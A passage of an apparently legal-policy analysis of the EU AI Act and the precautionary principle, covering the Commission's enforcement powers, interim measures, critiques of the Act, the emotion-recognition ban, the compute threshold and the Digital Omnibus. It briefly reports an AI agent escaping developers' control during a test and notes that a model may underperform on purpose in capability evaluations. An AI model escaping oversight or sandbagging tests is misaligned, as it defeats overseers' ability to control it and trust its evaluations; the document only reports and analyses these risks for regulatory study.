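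The chapter also requires the company to complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the cautious default in recital (a), companies will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with less advanced ones. Recital (c) balances this by requiring the effort to be proportionate to the risk.

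The code departs from the Commission's Communication on who decides how much uncertain risk society should accept. The Communication leaves that decision to politically responsible authorities. Under the code, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must describe and justify them to the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models. A company that profits from releasing a model is a poor substitute for an accountable authority. The arrangement is consistent with the principle only if the Commission is able and willing to overrule the company.

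### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the legal means to do so. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission can also evaluate a model before its release. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

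Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. This threshold resembles the one in the case law because it requires evidence but not proof of harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a detailed measure adopted under an existing law, governs how the Commission uses these powers. Evaluators may demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that runs it. They may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. These provisions address part of the difficulty METR met, because outside testers usually see only a model's answers. The Commission must also consider whether its experts have had contracts with AI providers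 in at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must declare their interests. These rules support the independence that *Pfizer* requires of scientific advice.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). One likely difficulty is that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. The precautionary principle could favour a narrow reading of that exemption, but it cannot remove it. The questioning was still the main enforcement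 news on 24 November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### Interim measures

The regulation's most precautionary provision is Article 5(3), which lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It may do so in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* shows that the March 2026 draft already contained this power.

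The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, defended the power on precautionary grounds. Uuk, its head of European policy and research, argued that the power lets the Commission act quickly, in line with a principle "firmly enshrined in EU law". Failures in a general-purpose model can spread rapidly to the many companies and users that depend on it, so the damage may be done before a slow investigation ends. The institute asked for the text to confirm that the Commission can also act against models already on the market, and for interim measures to remain available after formal proceedings open.

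The Commission made neither change. The final text has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The power still applies only "before opening proceedings", and the text still mentions keeping a model off the market only as an example. An order against a model already on sale therefore seems possible, but a provider could contest it. Restricting the power to the period before proceedings is harder to justify, because new evidence of danger may well emerge during an investigation.

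The power is also less precautionary than its supporters suggest. The Commission needs both an urgent risk and a prima facie finding (one that holds on first examination) that the provider has broken the Act. Uncertainty about a model's safety is therefore not enough if the provider has met its duties. In practice, uncertainty and breach may overlap, because failing to properly assess an uncertain systemic risk may itself breach the Act.

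A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The Commission based the regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which concern the arrangements for evaluations and fines, and it is debatable whether they allow it to create that power. The Commission lost *Artegodan* because it lacked the power to act.

### Arguments for more precaution

Amodio thinks the Act contains too little precaution. In environmental governance, she argues, uncertainty is a reason to act, whereas AI governance follows innovation and treats uncertainty as a temporary problem that more data will solve. She regards only the Act's bans as explicitly precautionary. The rest of the Act sorts systems by risk level, on the assumption that technical safeguards can make most of them acceptable.

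Amodio's criticism is strongest for high-risk systems. The duty to manage risks applies to systems on the Act's list, so a system that becomes dangerous through an unexpected use may escape it. The rules for high-risk systems also rely heavily on technical standards that industry helps to write. Amodio would bring affected people and a wider range of experts into these decisions. Her contrast is less convincing for frontier models, where signatories of the code must look for risks that may emerge later and the Commission can intervene on a substantiated concern. The bans are also less precautionary than she suggests, since the ban on manipulation applies only where harm is at least reasonably likely.

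Gulotta wants precaution to shape innovation itself, not just how the Act is interpreted. Authorities could, for example, keep deepfake tools off platforms that children use while the psychological effects remain unknown. She also wants stronger public oversight, because the Act relies heavily on companies assessing themselves and requires a fundamental-rights assessment for only a small share of high-risk systems. But she also suggests that when a technology seriously threatens rights, the only option may be to avoid it until science is certain that it is safe. This goes beyond EU law, because the court rejected that zero-risk standard in *Pfizer*.

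The most ambitious use of the principle would be to establish a legal duty to regulate AI. Druzin and colleagues derive such a duty from international law. They assume that AI has an unknown but nonzero probability of causing human extinction, which would be irreversible. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, so uncertainty cannot excuse inaction, and that the human right to life requires states to act against the threat. In their view, the AI Act does not fulfil this duty because it does not directly address the risk of extinction.

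The argument has two weaknesses. The legal content of the precautionary principle is disputed, as the authors acknowledge, so it is an uncertain source for such a large obligation. The argument also needs a way to separate serious threats from speculative ones, because almost any powerful technology carries some risk. EU law separates them by requiring scientific evidence. Evidence that AI agents can escape their developers' control would help meet that requirement, but it would not show which rules states should adopt.

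EU law gives some support for a duty to take precautions. In *Artegodan*, the court wrote that authorities are required to act, and in *Blaise*, the Court of Justice reviewed whether a law was precautionary enough. Someone challenging the AI Act as too weak would still have to show that the legislature made a manifest error, which would be very difficult while the Act gives the Commission power to inspect and restrict models. A complaint that the Commission had ignored strong evidence about a particular model would be more likely to succeed, though the Commission would still have wide discretion over how to respond.

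## Whether precaution goes too far in AI rules

Critics of the AI Act make a political objection and a legal one. The political objection is that precaution makes EU rules too strict and slows growth and innovation in Europe. The legal objection is that some of the Act's rules do not meet the precautionary principle's own conditions. Whether a rule is lawful is a separate question from whether it is good policy, and a court can annul even a sensible rule if nobody examined the evidence for it.

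### Draghi's criticism

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, objected in his 2024 report *The future of European competitiveness* that many EU laws take a "precautionary approach". He meant that they prescribe business practices in advance to avert possible harm. His example was the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed".

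Draghi uses "precautionary" more loosely than the EU courts do. A rule that applies before any harm occurs may be preventive instead of precautionary if the risk is already well understood. The legislature also meant the threshold to catch the most capable models, so it is not a flaw that leading models exceed it. Draghi's main concern is the cost of complying with burdensome rules. Large companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford it, but a young company may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

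Draghi's report puts the EU's share of global funding for AI start-ups at 6%, against 61% for the United States. The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, a month before the report came out, so it can hardly have caused that gap. Draghi also blames the fragmented single market and poorly focused research spending.

A year later, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) called more specifically for a pause in the next stage of the rules, on high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said, however, that the first bans had caused no major complications and that the codes of practice had clarified companies' responsibilities. More broadly, he wanted regulators to judge models after the fact, by their "real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks".

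According to Kroet and Genovese in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, had already asked for a two-year pause that July. More than 50 organisations, including the European Consumer Organisation, had warned against any delay and said there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

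Draghi's proposed temporary pause may be compatible with the precautionary principle, but his proposal to act only on demonstrated risks would abandon it, because the principle allows authorities to act before a risk is proven. Waiting for proof may be acceptable for a shopping assistant that makes poor recommendations, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen could do irreparable damage before anyone has demonstrated the risk.

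Draghi's argument for pausing the high-risk rules is itself precautionary in form. He does not know how much the rules will harm innovation, and he treats that uncertainty as a reason to delay them.

### The risks of doing nothing

A more general objection to precaution is that inaction carries risks too. Some patients may die because AI software that looks for tumours makes mistakes, but if the regulator keeps the software off the market, others may die because a radiologist missed a tumour it would have found. A principle that forbade every choice that might cause serious harm would forbid both allowing the software and banning it, so it would be useless as a guide.

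EU law does not contain the absolute version of the principle that the objection defeats. Article 191(3) TFEU and the Commission's 2000 Communication both require authorities to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. The regulator would have to estimate the deaths from acting and from not acting, and look for options in between, such as letting the hospital use the software alongside a radiologist.

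The comparison still leaves a problem, because EU law gives public health priority over economic interests. A company that complains of lost sales will usually fail, even if those sales would have paid for useful research. The objection has more force when the lost benefit is to health, as with the tumour software. The priority for health then favours neither side, and the regulator needs evidence about both the health risk and the lost health benefit.

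On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics group offered a partial way to choose in a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They recommend letting lower-risk applications move faster, while requiring stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want the EU to avoid weakening existing legislation and to build the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

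Reversibility is a good criterion because mistakes that can be reversed do less harm. A regulator who has delayed a harmless product can release it later, whereas nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights and others have copied them. The court in *Pfizer* likewise considered it important that antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to reverse. But the criterion does not always favour delay, because patients may die while waiting for a useful product. The Act already includes both of the advisers' criteria to some extent, since Article 7(2) requires the Commission to consider a system's autonomy and whether its effects are reversible before adding a use to the high-risk list.

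### Whether the Act follows the risk

Ebers (2024), a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that important parts of the Act do not follow actual risk. He favours risk-based regulation and measures the Act against the EU's general requirement of proportionality, not against the precautionary principle. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the research, which Ebers states was independent.

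Ebers's most serious criticism is that the risk categories rest on too little evidence. The Commission admitted in its impact assessment that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. It relied heavily on public consultations with closed questions and suggested answers instead of studying AI in actual use. The Parliament and the Council then proposed further bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

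A precautionary law can be lawful even when evidence is scarce, but *Pfizer* requires a thorough scientific assessment, and a consultation mostly collects opinions. Ebers's criticism on this point concerns proportionality, but it also applies to precaution. A court would still probably consider other evidence, and it would overturn the legislature's choice only for a manifest error.

Ebers also objects that the Act does not weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. Some opaque medical systems, for example, are more accurate than systems whose reasoning doctors can follow. The EU's medical device rules let a manufacturer justify such a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows this. He concedes that the Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, but he wants them to count as a separate criterion rather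 than as one factor among many.

He argues that the fixed list of high-risk uses is both too wide and too narrow. A tool that only finds duplicate entries in a dataset can be covered because of the sector it is used in, and the provider must then document why it should be exempt. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may affect their mental health but escape the high-risk rules because it is not a medical device. The first complaint is weak under the precautionary principle, since an authority may require a producer to supply the evidence for a particular type of product. The second complaint is that the rules protect people too little.

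Ebers thinks the Commission can repair most of these faults through guidelines and amendments to the lists. The safety engineering rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" offers a model. It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Article 9 of the Act can work in a similar way. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. As safety methods improve, providers must do more, so a bias that no developer can remove today may be acceptable until someone finds a remedy.

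This reading makes the high-risk rules more flexible, but it does not define how much discrimination or loss of privacy is acceptable. The provider is the first to judge that, and has an interest in setting the limit high.

### Measuring an uncertain risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without explaining how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the method can change the result. The simplest method multiplies the probability of each possible harm, P(E), by its severity, s(E), and adds up the results:

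expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

A regulator who looked only at expected risk, meaning probability multiplied by severity, could treat a possible catastrophe as a smaller problem than a likely but much less severe harm. For example, a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm with a severity of 1,000,000 has an expected risk of 1, while a system with a 50% chance of causing harm with a severity of 10 has an expected risk of 5.

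Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act gives the severity of harm priority over its probability. For example, the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has some exceptions, applies without any calculation of how likely harm is. This only partly matches *Pfizer*, where severity lowered the probability an authority needs but did not remove the need for evidence.

The authors also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method gives them a low score. A provider could run few tests, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Even if 300 independent trials produce no harm, the true rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 10,000 harmful cases in a million uses. Requiring providers to report the upper limit would be a cautious way to treat missing data. It would also reward testing, because more trials without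 harm lower the limit.

The paper tries to reconcile measuring risk with protecting fundamental rights through a two-step account in which the Act does weigh benefits. The legislature first balances the possible harm against the purpose of the system, then balances the reduction in risk against the burden on companies and regulators. This is a plausible interpretation of the final text. However, a court applying the precautionary principle would ask whether the legislature had good evidence when it struck the balance, and the account does not show that it did.

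This section applies the courts' test to two contested rules, a ban and a numerical threshold. The results are applications of the case law, not court rulings.

### The ban on emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. For instance, an employer may not use software that scores call-centre staff on how cheerful their voices sound.

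Recital 44 gives the legislature's reasons. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always express an emotion the same way. The systems are unreliable, and their results may not carry over from one group or setting to another. The systems may therefore lead to discrimination, and they intrude on people's private lives. Workers and pupils are especially exposed because employers and schools have power over them.

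The ban identifies a specific harm, as the test requires. But that harm, like bias in a hiring tool, fits the precautionary principle poorly. Recital 44 is mainly about discrimination and intrusion, although stress from constant monitoring could affect health.

The evidence is also thinner than in *Pfizer*. The recital describes serious scientific concerns without citing a study or estimating how often the systems misjudge people. The Commission's original proposal did not contain the ban, so its impact assessment did not weigh the ban's costs and benefits. The legislature added the ban during negotiations, a good example of the practice Ebers criticises.

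However, the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools does not depend much on precaution. Unreliable software will misjudge workers and pupils, which is a foreseeable harm, and reliable software lets employers and schools detect feelings that people have chosen not to reveal. Scientists may disagree about how well the software works, but there is a reason to restrict it either way. Protecting privacy and equality is therefore a firmer ground for the ban than scientific uncertainty.

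Instead of banning emotion recognition in workplaces and education, the legislature could have treated these systems as high-risk, required independent accuracy tests, or allowed their use only with consent. But accuracy tests would not prevent the intrusion, and consent means little when people could lose their job for refusing. A rule against using the results in grading or dismissal would still leave people under observation. These are good reasons for going further, and the ban is not total because it exempts medical and safety uses. Gasiola and colleagues cite this exception as evidence that the legislature weighed a system's purpose against its harm.

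Consistency is the harder condition to meet. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education but generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. Police and border guards also have great power over the people they deal with, so the imbalance of power cannot fully explain the difference. A court would probably still uphold the ban, since the legislature has wide discretion over such choices and the Commission must keep the bans under review.

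### The computing threshold

Draghi singled out the second rule, Article 51(2). It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

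Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's risk. Ebers points out that risk also depends on the model's design, the quality of its training and how people use it, and that models below the threshold can outperform larger ones. The threshold also excludes the computing power a model uses when it answers, which can improve its performance. Ebers adds that politics influenced the threshold, because France and Germany lobbied to keep the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

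The threshold is a first filter and does not settle which models are dangerous, so those objections are not decisive. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other criteria, such as capability or the number of users. The rule therefore shifts the burden of producing evidence to the companies best able to supply it, and only for a defined class of products, which the Communication allows.

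Regulators could classify models by testing what they can do instead of by the computing power used to train them. Such tests measure danger more directly, but they come later, and a model may underperform on purpose. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, so it knows in advance which duties are likely to apply. A computing threshold is therefore a reasonable starting point, provided that tests then determine how strict the safeguards must be.

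The threshold works less well as a lasting rule. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, dangerous models may fall below it. As hardware gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would exclude some of those models but would also miss more of the dangerous ones.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold and add other benchmarks when technological progress makes that necessary. Ebers wants the Commission to base such changes on real-world evidence. In November 2026, the chief scientific advisers and the ethics group also asked for regulation to evolve in step with the technology. The precautionary principle's duty of review supports both positions. A challenge to the original threshold would probably fail, because the legislature had little data and needed some dividing line. The Commission's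 position would be harder to defend if it kept the threshold unchanged despite strong evidence that it no longer identified the riskiest models.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has since revised parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* in November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

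| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

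The Omnibus also narrows the high-risk category. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an AI system in a product now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the EU will rely on sector-specific rules for machinery instead of applying both the AI Act and the machinery regulation.

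The new bans cover tools designed to produce abusive images, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendments did not roll back any rule already in force, so the ban on emotion recognition remains. The EU adopted the pause Draghi wanted for high-risk systems, but not his wider proposal to act only on demonstrated risks.

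### Whether delay could breach the principle

The legislature justified the postponement by noting that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory systems. Without standards, companies would struggle to know how to comply, and some might produce paperwork that did little for safety. According to the recitals, the aim was to make compliance easier without lowering the level of protection.

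That is true of the Act's eventual requirements, but protection is lower in the meantime. A provider can sell a hiring tool until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Some products may be exempt for longer, because under Article 111(2) the requirements generally do not apply to systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline.

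Someone challenging the delay could rely on the duty to take precautions, which has some support in *Artegodan* and *Blaise*. The deadline for a direct action against the Omnibus has passed, so a new challenge would have to reach the Court through a national court, as *Blaise* did.

The claim would be strongest for a system that might endanger health or safety and that no other law controlled adequately. The claimant would need to provide evidence of that danger and show that the legislature ignored it or made some other manifest error. For a medical device, the EU could reply that the medical device rules still apply. For a hiring tool, it could point to discrimination and data protection laws, and argue that the principle does not cover that kind of risk. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect the duties for frontier models, where the case for precaution is strongest.

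The present delay could therefore probably be justified. A further delay would be harder to justify if the standards were ready by then, or if there were evidence that unregulated systems had injured people in the meantime.
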